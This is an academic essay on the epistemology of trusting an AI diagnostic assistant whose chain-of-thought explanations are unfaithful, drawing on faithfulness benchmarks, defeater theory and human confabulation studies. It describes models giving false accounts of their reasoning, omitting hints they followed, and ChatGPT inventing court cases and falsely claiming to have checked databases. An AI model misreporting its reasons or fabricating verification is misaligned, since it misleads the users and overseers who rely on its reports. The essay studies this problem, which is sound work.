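Pollock also applied the idea to success rates, in *Self-Defeating Arguments*. If most of an assistant's answers are right, that is a reason to believe its latest answer, and a higher rate makes the reason stronger. Learning that the answer belongs to a narrower group with a lower rate undercuts that reason. *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* (2013) gives a version of the rule in which any different rate undercuts the reason, even a higher one. This version seems better, since a doctor who learns that her case belongs to a more successful group should also stop using the overall rate.

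The narrower group's accuracy rate then replaces the overall rate. If it is above one half, the doctor still has some reason to believe the answer. If it is below one half, she has reason to think the answer is wrong, so the discovery undercuts her original reason for believing the answer and also rebuts the answer itself.

### From 90% to 60%, or to 95%

Suppose the assistant has given 1,000 diagnoses, of which 900 were right, and reruns showed that 100 of them would have been different without a colleague's guess. If 60 of those 100 were right, 840 of the other 900 were right, or 93%. The doctor should have been 90% confident in the diagnosis before the rerun, and should be 60% confident now that it has shown that the guess changed the answer. If the rerun had shown that the guess made no difference, her confidence should have risen to 93%.

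But suppose the colleagues who write in these notes are very good, and 95 of the 100 answers were right. The same discovery should then raise her confidence from 90% to 95%. The explanation is equally false in both versions and leaves out the same guess, but the guesses differ in how often they are right. The effect on her confidence therefore depends on what the hidden influence was, not on the fact that it was hidden.

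Even a good hidden influence can mislead her in another way, by making her count one opinion twice. Suppose the colleague had already told her "embolism", and she took the assistant's answer as a second opinion. If she started from even odds and treated the two opinions as independent, with the colleague right 95% of the time and the assistant 90%, she would multiply odds of 19 to 1 by 9 to 1 and become 99.4% confident. But the assistant only repeated the colleague's answer, so she should be 95% confident.

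The doctor should still think embolism more likely than pneumonia, the diagnosis the rerun produced. The 60% figure already accounts for any rebutting defeater that the rerun might seem to provide, because the assistant would have changed every answer in that group. If 60% of the original answers in the group were right, the different answers from the reruns can have been right at most 40% of the time.

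Her test for hidden influences may also be imperfect. Suppose it flags 80 of the 100 answers driven by a guess and mistakenly flags 45 of the other 900. If 60% of the guess-driven answers and 93% of the others are right, then about 90 of the 125 flagged answers are right. A flag should therefore lower her confidence from 90% to 72%, not to 60%.

The discovery can even let her use evidence she couldn't properly use before. While she thought the assistant had weighed the heart rate and oxygen level, adding those readings to its diagnosis would have counted them twice. Now she knows it ignored them, so she can count them herself. If such readings are three times as common in patients with a clot as in patients without one, they raise her confidence from 60% to about 82%. This assumes the colleague didn't base the guess on the same readings, though someone who saw the patient may well have done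 so. For a patient who bleeds easily and should be treated only if a clot is more than 80% likely, the increase could decide whether she gives the drugs.

### What the doctor was relying on

How much the discovery of an unfaithful explanation matters also depends on why the doctor believed the diagnosis. If she judged the two readings herself, the discovery doesn't change her reasons for believing it.

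But the doctor may have treated the explanation as a report of what the assistant did. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* describes a similar case. Mark believes that his computer has a hardware fault because his wife told him that Peter, an expert, had said so. He then learns that the claim came from John, who he thinks knows little about computers. One of the beliefs supporting Mark's conclusion was false, though this doesn't show that the computer is fine. Likewise, the doctor falsely believed that the assistant had weighed the readings.

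People can discover three different things about a system's explanations: that this one is false, that many of them are false, or that there isn't one. Suppose that the assistant's explanation was false for all 100 answers that a guess drove and faithful for the other 900, and that 60 of the 100 were right. The doctor's confidence should then change as follows:

| What she relied on | 10% of this assistant's explanations are false | This explanation is false | There is no explanation |
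|---|---|---|---|
| The track record | Stays at 90% | Falls from 90% to 60% | Stays at 90% |
| The track record, and the explanation as a report | Falls from 93% to 90% | Falls from 93% to 60% | 90%, since nothing supports 93% |
| Only the explanation, as a report | Her reason is weaker, but she has no figure for it | She loses her reason | She never had a reason |

The doctor who relied on the track record can ignore the fact that 10% of explanations are false, because the record already includes the answers that came with them. This holds only if nothing else has changed. If the assistant has recently begun to copy guesses more often, for example, the old record no longer describes it.

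If the assistant gives no explanation, the doctor should remain 90% confident only if the omission is unrelated to whether the answer is correct. If the assistant tends to leave out explanations in hard cases, she should use its success rate on answers without them. A doctor with neither an explanation nor a track record has what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a *no-reason defeater*, the realisation that she has no reason for a belief that needs one.

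A doctor may be unable to say which of these things convinced her. Scott Sturgeon argues that evidence undercuts a belief only in combination with beliefs about what that belief is based on. If so, the discovery might not undercut the diagnosis of a doctor who has no view about what she based it on. *Undercutting Defeat* replies that this is wrong for beliefs inferred from other beliefs, though it accepts that there is a problem for those that aren't. The doctor presumably inferred her diagnosis from what the assistant told her, so on this view the discovery undercuts it whatever she thinks her basis was.

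Later evidence can also cancel a defeater. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, someone learns that blue light is shining on some widgets that look blue, then takes one out of the light and sees that it really is blue. Similarly, if a scan showed a clot, the explanation would still be false, but it would no longer be a reason to doubt the doctor's diagnosis.

### Whether unfaithful explanations go with wrong answers

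The 60% and 95% figures are invented. Early measurements seemed to show that more accurate models had less faithful explanations. Bentham, Stringham and Marasovic examined one such measure in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024). It counts reasoning as unfaithful if the model gives the same answer with and without it. After they corrected for models' habit of favouring certain answer options, measured unfaithfulness rose with accuracy, which accounted for about 74% of the variation. They took this as a reason to doubt the measure. A model that already knows an answer will usually give it with or without written reasoning, so the measure may mostly have detected which models found the questions easy.

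*the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a blog post, makes a similar point about tests that insert errors into a model's reasoning. A machine might take control of a person's voice, make her say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and then let her finish the sentence "The language most commonly spoken in Paris is". If she says "French", she is right, but such a test would count her as unfaithful.

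Some definitions of unfaithfulness depend on whether the answer is correct. *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought* (2024) called a chain of thought unfaithful if wrong reasoning led to a right answer or right reasoning led to a wrong one. On one set of logic problems, 17 of 50 chains were unfaithful in this sense, and most of those had wrong reasoning and a right answer. But this definition excludes wrong answers with wrong reasoning, so we can learn little from this result about how often answers with false explanations are wrong.

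Later work compared individual answers. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, had two experts label more than 1,000 chains of thought, which four models had written for questions in logic, maths, biology and general facts. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, analysed the data that Shen and colleagues released. They found that the accompanying documentation had swapped some of the labels' meanings, an error that has since been corrected. The counts in the original paper and in the released data differ, but they point the same way:

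| Experts' label | Right answers, original paper | Right answers, released data |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 605 of 794 (76%) | 682 of 963 (71%) |
| Unfaithful | 185 of 389 (48%) | 107 of 340 (31%) |

In the released data, 61% of all answers were right. Someone who knew only that the experts had labelled a chain unfaithful should therefore have lowered her confidence in its answer from 61% to 31%, which is low enough to be a reason to think the answer is wrong.

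Applying that drop to the embolism case would be a mistake, because the experts' labels probably mix unfaithfulness with bad reasoning. The experts couldn't see what had happened inside the models, so they looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness. More than half of the chains they labelled unfaithful were what Shen and colleagues call *spurious reasoning chains*, with gaps, contradictions or irrelevant steps. Shen and colleagues say that an error in reasoning needn't make a chain unfaithful, and bad reasoning tends to lead to wrong answers even when it is reported accurately. The embolism assistant's explanation had none of these flaws in reasoning.

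Hard questions may also produce both wrong answers and unfaithful chains. On the logic questions, the experts labelled 18% of chains unfaithful for easy problems and 38% for hard ones. A doctor who knows that a case is hard has already allowed for some of the extra risk of error, so an unfaithful explanation should lower her confidence less.

A doctor who uses an automatic test for unfaithfulness may also learn less about the explanation than the test's name suggests. When Angdembay and colleagues tried to predict the experts' labels, knowing whether the answer was wrong worked at least as well as any of the formulas they tested. It scored 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only a language model acting as a judge clearly did better, scoring 0.78 overall, 0.83 on right answers and 0.68 on wrong ones. A measure based on deleting steps scored 0.35, worse than chance, likely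 in part because a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing. The tools were weakest on wrong answers, where most of the unfaithful chains were.

Studies that define faithfulness differently find little or no link with accuracy. *RFEval* (2026) inserted reasoning for a wrong answer and checked whether models followed it. After adjusting for differences between models and between tasks, it found a correlation of 0.09 between accuracy and faithfulness, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.31. The correlation compares whole sets of answers, so it doesn't show whether a particular unfaithful answer is more likely to be wrong. One model can be more accurate and less faithful than another even if each model is wrong more often when its reasoning is unfaithful.

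Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measured individual answers without relying on human labels. A language model first worked out which earlier steps in a chain logically support each later step and the answer. The researchers then measured how much the tested model's predictions depended on those supporting steps and how much on the rest of the earlier text:

unfaithfulness = dependence on other steps ÷ (dependence on supporting steps + dependence on other steps)

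An answer's unfaithfulness score is the percentage of its dependence on the chain of thought that falls on steps that don't support it. For one model, this score was slightly higher for right answers than for wrong ones on two sets of maths problems, but higher for wrong answers on questions that required combining several facts. Liu and colleagues found no consistent link between the score and correctness across their five models. However, the score correlated with the models' uncertainty about their answers, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80.

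Their measure tests how a model uses its own written steps, so it may not reliably detect influences that come from the question, such as the colleague's guess. When the researchers gave a model an expert's endorsement of its earlier answer and told it not to mention the endorsement, the answer's score rose only from 3.1% to 5.0% on one set of maths problems.

The mixed results make sense if an answer with a rationalised explanation is about as reliable as the process that produced the answer. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied three small models. When one of them, Mistral-7B, was confident of an answer before it wrote any reasoning, its reasoning was shorter, gave fewer grounds for rejecting the other options and usually supported that answer. This happened whether the answer was right or wrong.

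Mistral-7B answered 71% of common-sense questions correctly without written reasoning and 69% with it, so an explanation that only defended its first answer would have been no reason to lower confidence in that answer. Another model, OLMo2-7B, answered 24% of maths questions correctly without written reasoning and 53% with it. A reader who thought it had worked out a maths answer would be much too confident if its explanation only defended a first guess.

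### Unmentioned hints and contradictory answers

Models mention correct hints less often than incorrect ones. This may suggest that an answer is more likely to be right when its explanation doesn't mention a hint.

Suppose models mention 40% of the correct hints they follow and 60% of the incorrect ones, a gap close to what Redwood Research found after its separate checks. If half of 100 followed hints are correct, 30 correct and 20 incorrect hints go unmentioned, so 60% of the answers that don't mention the hint are right. If only 10 of the 100 are correct, 6 correct and 36 incorrect hints go unmentioned, so 14% of those answers are right. The lack of a mention slightly raises the chance that an answer is right, from 50% to 60% in the first case and from 10% to 14% in the second, but the reliability of the hints matters much more.

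This calculation also applies only to answers that followed a hint, so a reader who doesn't know whether there was a hint can't use it. A reader who knows what the hint was can look into how reliable its source is.

A reader may also be able to check the argument itself. Angdembay and colleagues show a maths problem that Llama-3.1-8B got wrong without help. When given a hint towards the right answer, the model wrote a sound derivation that never mentioned the hint. Once a reader has checked the derivation, the fact that it mentions no hint gives her no further reason to believe the answer.

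Contradictory answers to paired questions are a different kind of evidence, because one of the answers must be wrong even if both explanations are faithful. Pollock imagines two equally reliable friends, one of whom says it is raining while the other says it is a fine day. He holds that someone with no other evidence should believe neither. Likewise, a reader who has only the model's two answers, and no reason to trust one more than the other, should be 50% confident in each.

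When a model contradicts itself, asking the questions again can help show which answer is right. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave contradictory answers about the river and the salt flat, but it gave the correct one far more consistently than the wrong one. Such consistency is some reason to trust an answer more, though not a conclusive one, since a model biased towards "no" might give a wrong "no" very consistently.

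### Whether a false explanation discredits the system

A false explanation is a clue to what produced the answer, but it is also something the assistant told the doctor. If the assistant said that it weighed the heart rate and oxygen level when it didn't, it gave her a false statement along with its diagnosis. People trust a witness less after catching them in one false statement, even if it was about something else. Likewise, each false explanation is a reason to trust the assistant less.

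*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) gives this argument some support. It holds that trusting an AI system is rational when the system meets certain conditions, including demonstrated reliability and transparency about its limitations. An assistant that often misreports the grounds for its diagnoses arguably fails the transparency condition, even if those diagnoses are accurate.

There is a good case for judging the reliability of an assistant's answers separately from that of its explanations. Suppose that 900 of an assistant's 1,000 diagnoses are true, but only 500 of its 1,000 accounts of how it reached them are. If all these statements count equally, the assistant is 70% reliable, but a doctor deciding how far to trust it needs the separate figures, which are 90% for the diagnoses and 50% for the accounts. This is the problem of choosing a process type again. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account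 of how it added 36 and 59 is a reason to distrust what it says about its methods, but not much of a reason to distrust its sums. People can also be good at recognising faces and bad at saying how they do it.

The comparison with a witness is strongest when the witness lied, because someone who lies about one thing may lie about others. If a model misreports its reasons because it tends to write what pleases the user, that tendency could also affect its answers. But its answers may be unaffected if it misreports its reasons only because its training never connected its methods with its descriptions of them.

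An explanation can also make false claims about the world. The embolism assistant's only false claim was about itself, but when models gave different release dates for the same film to support different answers, at least one date was wrong. That error counts directly against their reliability about films.

The argument has more force when the assistant's diagnoses have no track record. A doctor trying a new assistant may have little besides its explanations to judge it by, so a false one gives her some reason for caution, though she can't say how much. Once she has a large record of diagnoses checked by scans, that record should count for far more than what the explanations suggest about the assistant's honesty.

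A hospital could test whether an AI assistant's diagnoses are less accurate when its explanations of them are false. It would take cases where scans had settled the diagnosis and rerun each one with the suspected influences removed, to find out which explanations were false. Whoever sorted the explanations should not know which diagnoses were right, because that could affect their judgment. The hospital would then compare the accuracy of diagnoses with false explanations to that of the rest, matching cases by difficulty. It would need about 200 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%. If the two groups were about equally accurate, a false explanation would be little reason to doubt that assistant's diagnoses. If the diagnoses with false explanations were less accurate, the difference would show roughly how far a doctor should lower her confidence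 in them.

Another test is to make a model's explanations more faithful and see whether its accuracy changes. Liu and colleagues trained a small model on its own correct solutions to maths problems, either in the ordinary way or with a method designed to make its reasoning more faithful and less wasteful. After ordinary training, the average unfaithfulness of its reasoning chains was 19.8% and its accuracy was 78.2%. After the other method, the figures were 18.3% and 78.8%. This suggests that faithfulness can improve without loss of accuracy, but the improvement was too small to show how a large one would affect accuracy.

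## Whether a system that misreports its reasons can itself be justified

A doctor can decide how much to trust an AI assistant's diagnosis without deciding whether the assistant is itself justified in making it. People also misreport their reasons, and few philosophers conclude that those people's beliefs are therefore unjustified. Anyone who judges AI systems more harshly has to identify a relevant difference between them and people.

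The original embolism assistant relied on a colleague's guess. A harder case is an assistant with good grounds and a false account of them. Suppose it diagnoses an embolism because of the patient's fast heart rate and low oxygen level, and would have answered differently if both had been normal. When the doctor asks why, it cites the patient's swollen calf. Swelling can be a sign of a clot in the leg, which may travel to the lung, and it is in the record, but it made no difference to the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 was false in a similar way. Whether such an assistant is justified depends on what its diagnosis is based on, and philosophers disagree about what basing is. (Assume for now that the assistant has beliefs.)

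### Reasons as causes

On a causal account, a belief is based on a reason if the reason produces or sustains the belief. But not every cause of a belief is a reason for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Alvin Plantinga's example of a man who sees Sylvia, gets flustered, spills hot tea on his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. His belief that he sees Sylvia helped cause his belief about his leg, but it isn't his reason for believing that his leg hurts.

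Causal theorists have proposed several ways to exclude such cases. Kevin McCain counts only direct causes. Roughly, a reason is a direct cause if changing it, with everything else relevant held fixed, would change the belief. Ru Ye requires that the reason cause the belief because the person takes it to support the belief. For John Turri, the way the reason causes the belief must manifest one of the person's cognitive traits, such as a habit of drawing a certain kind of inference.

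The assistant that cites the calf could pass all three tests. Changing the readings would change its diagnosis, as McCain requires. It may have learned that such readings support the diagnosis, and it may have a settled disposition to infer the diagnosis from them. None of the tests requires it to report its reasons correctly. It bases its diagnosis on the readings, so the diagnosis may be justified even though its remark about the calf is a mistake about its own reasoning. But the original assistant bases its diagnosis on the colleague's guess, however good the evidence it cites.

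Keith Lehrer argued against causal accounts with the case of a superstitious lawyer who trusts fortune-telling cards. Everyone believes the lawyer's client committed eight murders, but the cards convince the lawyer that the client is innocent of the eighth. He then finds a complicated argument that proves this, and he sees that it works. But he so badly wants the murderer of all eight victims to have been found that the argument alone could never have convinced him. Lehrer thinks the argument still gives him knowledge. Goldman disagreed, holding that the lawyer's belief isn't justified if the cards alone cause it.

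Someone who sides with Lehrer might prefer what Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, calls the doxastic account, on which basing depends on whether the reason seems good to the person. That could help the case for the original assistant, which cites good evidence that didn't influence its answer. But the lawyer understands why his argument works, whereas the assistant may have mentioned the heart rate only because doctors usually do when they diagnose an embolism. The doxastic account also seems too generous to people who rationalise. A man who believes something out of spite could acquire a well-based belief just by noticing a good argument for it, even if the argument did nothing to keep him believing.

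### Reasons a person stands by

Leite (2004), in *On Justifying and Being Justified*, rejects an assumption shared by most of these accounts, that the basis of a belief is settled before anyone asks about it. If that were so, people who gave their reasons would only be reporting a fact about their psychology, and someone whose stated reason turned out to be worthless could say that the belief might really be based on something better. Leite thinks we would rightly refuse to accept this. When a friend asks why you think a suspect is innocent, you normally look at the evidence and decide what you are prepared to rely on, rather than investigate the history of your belief.

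For Leite, holding a belief for a reason is partly a commitment. The person must accept the reason as adequate and be prepared to drop the belief, or look for better support, if the reason fails. The reason must also help to explain, in ordinary psychological terms, why the person has the belief. Finally, the person must be able to express the reason in thought or conversation, unless something like exhaustion, amnesia or repression prevents it. A mechanic who is bad with words can do this by tapping a part of the engine and telling the customer to listen.

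Leite considers someone who was influenced by good reasons but can offer only bad ones for his belief, though nothing is wrong with his memory or state of mind. Leite concludes that he never held the belief for the good reasons: "At most, those reasons affected him." By the same reasoning, an assistant that weighed the readings but could only say that the patient had arrived on a Tuesday would not hold its conclusion because of the readings, even though they affected it.

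The assistant that cites the swollen calf is in a better position, because the swelling is real evidence. But the readings, not the swelling, explain its diagnosis, and the assistant hasn't committed itself to the readings. On Leite's account, the diagnosis therefore seems to be based on neither the swelling nor the readings. Leite similarly says that when people rationalise, the reasons they sincerely give are not their reasons.

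The diagnosis might still be justified. Leite allows that a belief can be justified without being based on any particular reason, provided that the person could defend it well with what she already knows and doesn't hold it on bad grounds. The assistant could also make the swelling its reason from now on. Suppose that after it cites the swelling, a nurse tells it that the note about the calf belongs to another patient. If it had committed itself to that reason, it would become less confident until it found other support. If its confidence didn't change at all, it was never relying on the swelling. The engineer, by contrast, deletes the swelling from the record before the assistant answers, to learn what produced the answer.

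Leite's main argument starts from the fact that we criticise people for what they believe and expect them to do something about it. Leite thinks this would be unfair if their deliberation could never directly settle what their beliefs were based on, since the basis of a belief would then be no more their own doing than their heart rate. A causal theorist can reply that a belief may be badly founded even if nobody deserves criticism for it. That reply seems right for an AI system, because a hospital that asks whether a diagnosis was well founded usually wants to know whether to rely on it, not whether to blame the program.

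### People who misreport their reasons

Psychologists ran something very like the hint test on people almost fifty years before researchers ran it on language models. *Verbal Reports on Mental Processes* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 81 students memorised pairs of words. Some pairs were meant to prompt a particular answer later. For example, students who had learned "ocean–moon" might be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students giving the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%.

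Nisbett and Wilson then asked the students why they had given each answer. Nearly all could remember nearly all the word pairs, but they almost never mentioned one as a reason. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, their mothers used it, or they liked the box. When the experimenters asked directly whether the word pairs could have had an effect, about a third said they probably had.

That third may not have known either. Some students would have said "Tide" anyway, so Nisbett and Wilson compared the number who reported an influence with an estimate of the number who had really been influenced:

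awareness ratio = students who reported an influence ÷ (cued students who gave the answer − uncued students who gave it)

Suppose 20 of 100 cued students say "Tide", and 10 of 100 uncued students do. The cue then accounts for about 10 of the cued students' answers. If 5 students report that the cue influenced them, the ratio of reports to influenced answers is 50%. If 20 do, the ratio is 200%, and at least half of those reports must be wrong. The actual ratios for the eight words ranged from 0% to 244%. Subtracting the uncued answers is the same kind of correction that Chua and Evans later made for models that switch answers by accident.

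People can also credit the wrong influence. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, who hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach both at once, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third reported that the moving cord had helped. Some people had earlier seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. All of them said this hint had helped and the moving cord had not.

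These experiments don't show how often people misreport their reasons in ordinary life. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they add that their own predictions about what would influence people mostly failed too. Philosophers also dispute what the results mean. In the best-known study, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, and nobody mentioned its position. *Telling Just What We Know (2025)* argues that sceptics about introspection are wrong about what we should expect it to reveal in this case. A shopper who said a pair felt softer, for instance, might have been right about how it felt to her, even if its position made it feel that way.

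### Why most epistemologists don't condemn confabulators

Psychologists call it *confabulation* when someone sincerely gives a made-up explanation without realising it. Most epistemologists don't think this alone makes the person's belief unjustified. William Alston distinguished being justified from justifying, which is something a person does to show that she is justified. Robert Audi compared a justified believer to a child who has a good character but couldn't defend it against an attack. Leite, who disagrees with both, calls their position orthodox.

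Maier's experiment suggests a further reason to accept it. The people who solved the problem were wrong about where the idea had come from, but they were justified in believing it would work because they could see that a swinging cord would come within reach. A shopper who thinks the right-hand stockings are better made is worse off, because where a pair is placed is no evidence of its quality. A causal theorist can say that her belief is unjustified because its ground was bad. Reporting that ground accurately would not have made the belief any better justified.

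Others think reflection matters more. Nagel (2024), in *Reflection, confabulation, and reasoning*, cites BonJour and Declan Smithies as holding that knowledge requires passing some test of reflection, and Ernest Sosa as holding only that reflective knowledge is more admirable than unreflective knowledge. Hilary Kornblith, by contrast, argues that when people examine their own beliefs, they mostly endorse what they already thought and become more confident without becoming more accurate.

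Nagel thinks the value of reflection depends on what happened before it. Someone who has just worked through a problem can remember the steps and report them. Someone who used to solve such problems in stages, and now sees the answer at once, can still describe the stages. But someone who has made a random mistake has no good steps to remember, and will tend to accumulate arguments for the wrong answer.

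Nagel showed the same pattern in GPT-4, an older model, by asking how many pizzas to order for a basketball tournament. Ninety players would eat three slices each and 20 other people two each, which makes 310 slices, or 39 pizzas of eight slices. When GPT-4 worked this out in writing, its later explanation matched the steps it had written. When Nagel made it answer in one short sentence, it said 61. Asked to explain that answer, it calculated 41 pizzas, then 64, and never explained the 61. This is a single example, but it fits the finding by Hao and colleagues that the reasons a model gives often differ from what produced its answer. It also suggests that an explanation a model gives afterwards is more likely to be faithful if the model worked in writing first and can still read what it wrote.

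Confabulation by healthy people is a problem for Leite. The students who didn't credit the word pairs weren't exhausted or repressing anything. If ordinary ignorance of one's own mind is a special circumstance that excuses people from stating their reasons, it is hard to see why an AI system shouldn't have the same excuse. Otherwise, many ordinary beliefs may not be based on the reasons that produced them. Leite could reply that most people can give good reasons for most of what they believe, and can make those reasons their own by sincerely relying on them. That reply works only if people then act as their stated reasons require.

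### The charge of a double standard

In 2019, John Zerilli and colleagues used findings of this kind to argue that critics hold AI systems to a higher standard than people. Doctors and judges often can't report the real causes of their decisions, but society accepts the reasons they give. On this view, it would be unfair to reject an AI system because its explanations don't fully describe its workings. Cameron Buckner also argued that human decision-making is opaque and that a fair assessment would give people and neural networks similar scores.

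The argument supports less than it may seem to. If people's explanations are as unreliable as those of AI systems, we might respond by trusting people's explanations less. The argument also does not settle whether human and AI explanations go wrong equally often or in the same kinds of cases.

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, argues that a further difference lies in what happens after someone gives a reason. A manager might say that she rejected an applicant for lack of experience. If she then hires someone with even less, her colleagues will call her inconsistent. Because she expects this, she will tend to make her later decisions fit the reason she gave. Even if her statement was wrong about the first decision, it becomes a better guide to the next ones.

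Peters contrasts her with a common kind of AI explanation system, in which one program makes a decision and a separate program explains it. The explaining program varies the inputs, records how the decisions change and fits a simple model to the results. Suppose the deciding program predicts from people's ethnicity whether they will reoffend. Because age and ethnicity are correlated in its data, the explaining program cites age instead. This explanation doesn't cause the deciding program to start using age, so the explanation stays wrong until a programmer notices. Peters concludes only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than those of AI systems.

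Peters's evidence that people do regulate themselves in this way comes partly from studies of *choice blindness*. In one, people chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenters then secretly switched the pictures and asked people to explain their choice, and most explained a choice they hadn't made. When they chose between the same faces again, they tended to pick the one they had been tricked into defending. In another study, people who had unknowingly endorsed the opposite of their rating of a political statement often still held the new view a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it.

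This shows that people stick to choices they have explained, but it is weaker evidence that they apply the stated reasons to new cases. It also shows that self-regulation can make people more predictable without making them more likely to be right, since these people were sticking to the result of a trick.

Peters also points out that people seldom accuse each other of acting against their stated reasons, and takes this as a sign that the reasons are usually accurate. But people may fail to notice when the reasons are inaccurate. Nisbett and Wilson describe experiments in which people were less likely to help someone in distress when others were present. Participants denied that the others had influenced them, and people who only heard about the experiments also expected no such effect. Observers who share the participants' mistake about what influences people would have no reason to accuse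 them of inconsistency.

### Whether language models keep to their stated reasons

Peters's contrast fits a language model less well than it fits a pair of separate programs. The same network writes the answer and the explanation, and it reads both as it continues the conversation, so its explanation can affect its later answers.

Several experiments show that written reasons can have this effect. Mouseli and Moayedi's models acted on altered reasoning about which files were locked, and the thoughts that Hao and colleagues planted usually changed the models' lists. In both experiments the reasoning came before the action, whereas Peters is concerned with explanations that come afterwards. But a model that decides a second case in the same conversation also has its explanation of the first in its context.

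Consistency of this kind can do harm. Nagel recounts how a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT in 2023 to find precedents for a passenger's claim against an airline. It invented several court cases. When he asked whether one of them was real, it replied that it had double-checked and that the case was in the legal databases, which it couldn't access. Nagel explains that a chatbot's claim becomes part of the text it continues, which makes it more likely to invent support for the claim than to retract it. A person who had committed herself to the case would have looked it up and dropped it when she couldn't find it. ChatGPT kept to its claim without the readiness to give it up that Leite requires.

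In *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, Broersen (2025) argues that chatbots never act on the knowledge they express. A chatbot can recite the rules of chess perfectly, including obscure ones, and then make an illegal move. If it recommends an opening against a particular player and the user then says he is that player, it may not play that opening. It apologises for a mistake and then repeats it. Broersen got one chatbot to agree that it should comply with users' special requests, but it still responded after being asked to stop.

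These anecdotes are little evidence of how often current models behave like this, and people also break rules they can state. "Never" is also hard to reconcile with the results of Mouseli and Moayedi, whose models broke the file rules far less often when they first wrote out which files were locked. The content of that text affected what the models did, which is the kind of dependence Broersen says is missing, even if, as Broersen could reply, they were only following a pattern in the text.

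The evidence against self-regulation is stronger when models have to keep to a reason across separate conversations. When Gemini 2.5 Flash contradicted itself about the river and the salt flat, it didn't apply in one conversation the reasoning it had given in another. Such contradictions were rare in the best models Arcuschin and colleagues tested, but that doesn't show that those models were keeping to reasons they had given, because a model that can't read its earlier conversations has no record of those reasons.

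A hospital could test self-regulation directly, using new records in which the heart rate and oxygen level are normal but a colleague has guessed "embolism". Before seeing each new record, the assistant would diagnose the same earlier patient, and in half the trials it would also explain that diagnosis by citing the readings. Suppose it then followed the colleague's guess in 30% of the new records when it had given the explanation and in 80% when it had not. Giving the reason would then have changed how it decided. If the figure was 80% in both cases, the explanation had no such effect. The hospital should also repeat the test with each new record in a fresh conversation, since the assistant will usually diagnose its next patient in one.

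So Peters's reply needs a qualification for language models. A reason that a model states can affect its later answers in the same conversation, but if the model keeps no memory of its explanation, that explanation won't affect its answers in other conversations unless its developers train it to decide in the way it explains.

### Whether there is a believer at all

The discussion so far has assumed that the assistant has beliefs. Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that it doesn't even mean anything by its words. Their premises are that a sentence has a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models can't have those intentions.

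Their first premise rests on examples like "A bat is stuck in the window". A speaker who says this is talking about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, depending on which she meant. For the second, they point out that a model converts text into numbered tokens, and "bat" gets the same number whichever kind of bat the text is about. The same sort of network can be trained on proteins or brain scans, and they say it cannot detect that its numbers stand for words. If an ant happened to leave a trail in the sand that looked like the sentence about the bat, a passer-by might read a meaning into it, but the ant would have said nothing. They think the same is true of a language model.

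The point about tokens is weaker than it looks. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that a model starts with a generic set of numbers for each token, then adjusts it layer by layer to fit the surrounding text. Its later layers can therefore represent "bat" differently in a text about caves than in one about cricket. Millière and Buckner also warn that a model's initial training to predict tokens doesn't show that predicting tokens is all it does.

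One of their examples is Othello-GPT, a small network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers found that its activations contained a map of the board. When they altered the map to change which player held a square, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Some of its internal states therefore tracked the position of the pieces and guided its play. Later work suggests that it relied on many local rules rather than one consistent method, and a game is much simpler than the world that a medical record describes.

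Hattangadi and Schoubye also reply to philosophers who think that a model can borrow the meanings of its words from the people who wrote its training data. A student who has read only one false sentence about the mathematician Peano can still talk about Peano, because other people use the name for him. Hattangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a name requires intending to use it as others do, so someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark hasn't borrowed its reference.

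Broersen gives a different argument against attributing beliefs to language models. Believing something means committing to its truth while uncertain about it, and Broersen doubts that a language model is ever committed or uncertain in this way. A chatbot has knowledge only as a textbook does, by containing it without believing it. Broersen imagines training a model on texts that state the rules of chess wrongly but record correctly played games. The model would play correctly but state false rules, and nothing in its training would alert it to the conflict.

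This shows that training could separate what a model says from what it does, but not that ordinary training does so, because ordinary texts mostly describe the rules people play by. A person who learned chess from Broersen's books might also play well and recite the wrong rules, at least until someone pointed out the difference. We would need experiments to find out whether a model could then correct itself.

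The case that models have beliefs starts from what they do. Nagel says that there is a meaningful sense in which PaLM, an older Google model, believed that 3 + 6 = 9, because it consistently treated this as true when solving problems. Millière and Buckner describe a stronger argument by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever. They argue that we routinely and reliably recognise when someone is answering a question, and that we recognise it in language models too. Answering a question makes sense only as the act of something with beliefs and intentions, so if we are justified in saying that a model answers, we are justified in saying that it believes. A sceptic will reply that we also say a calculator answers, without meaning that it has beliefs or intentions.

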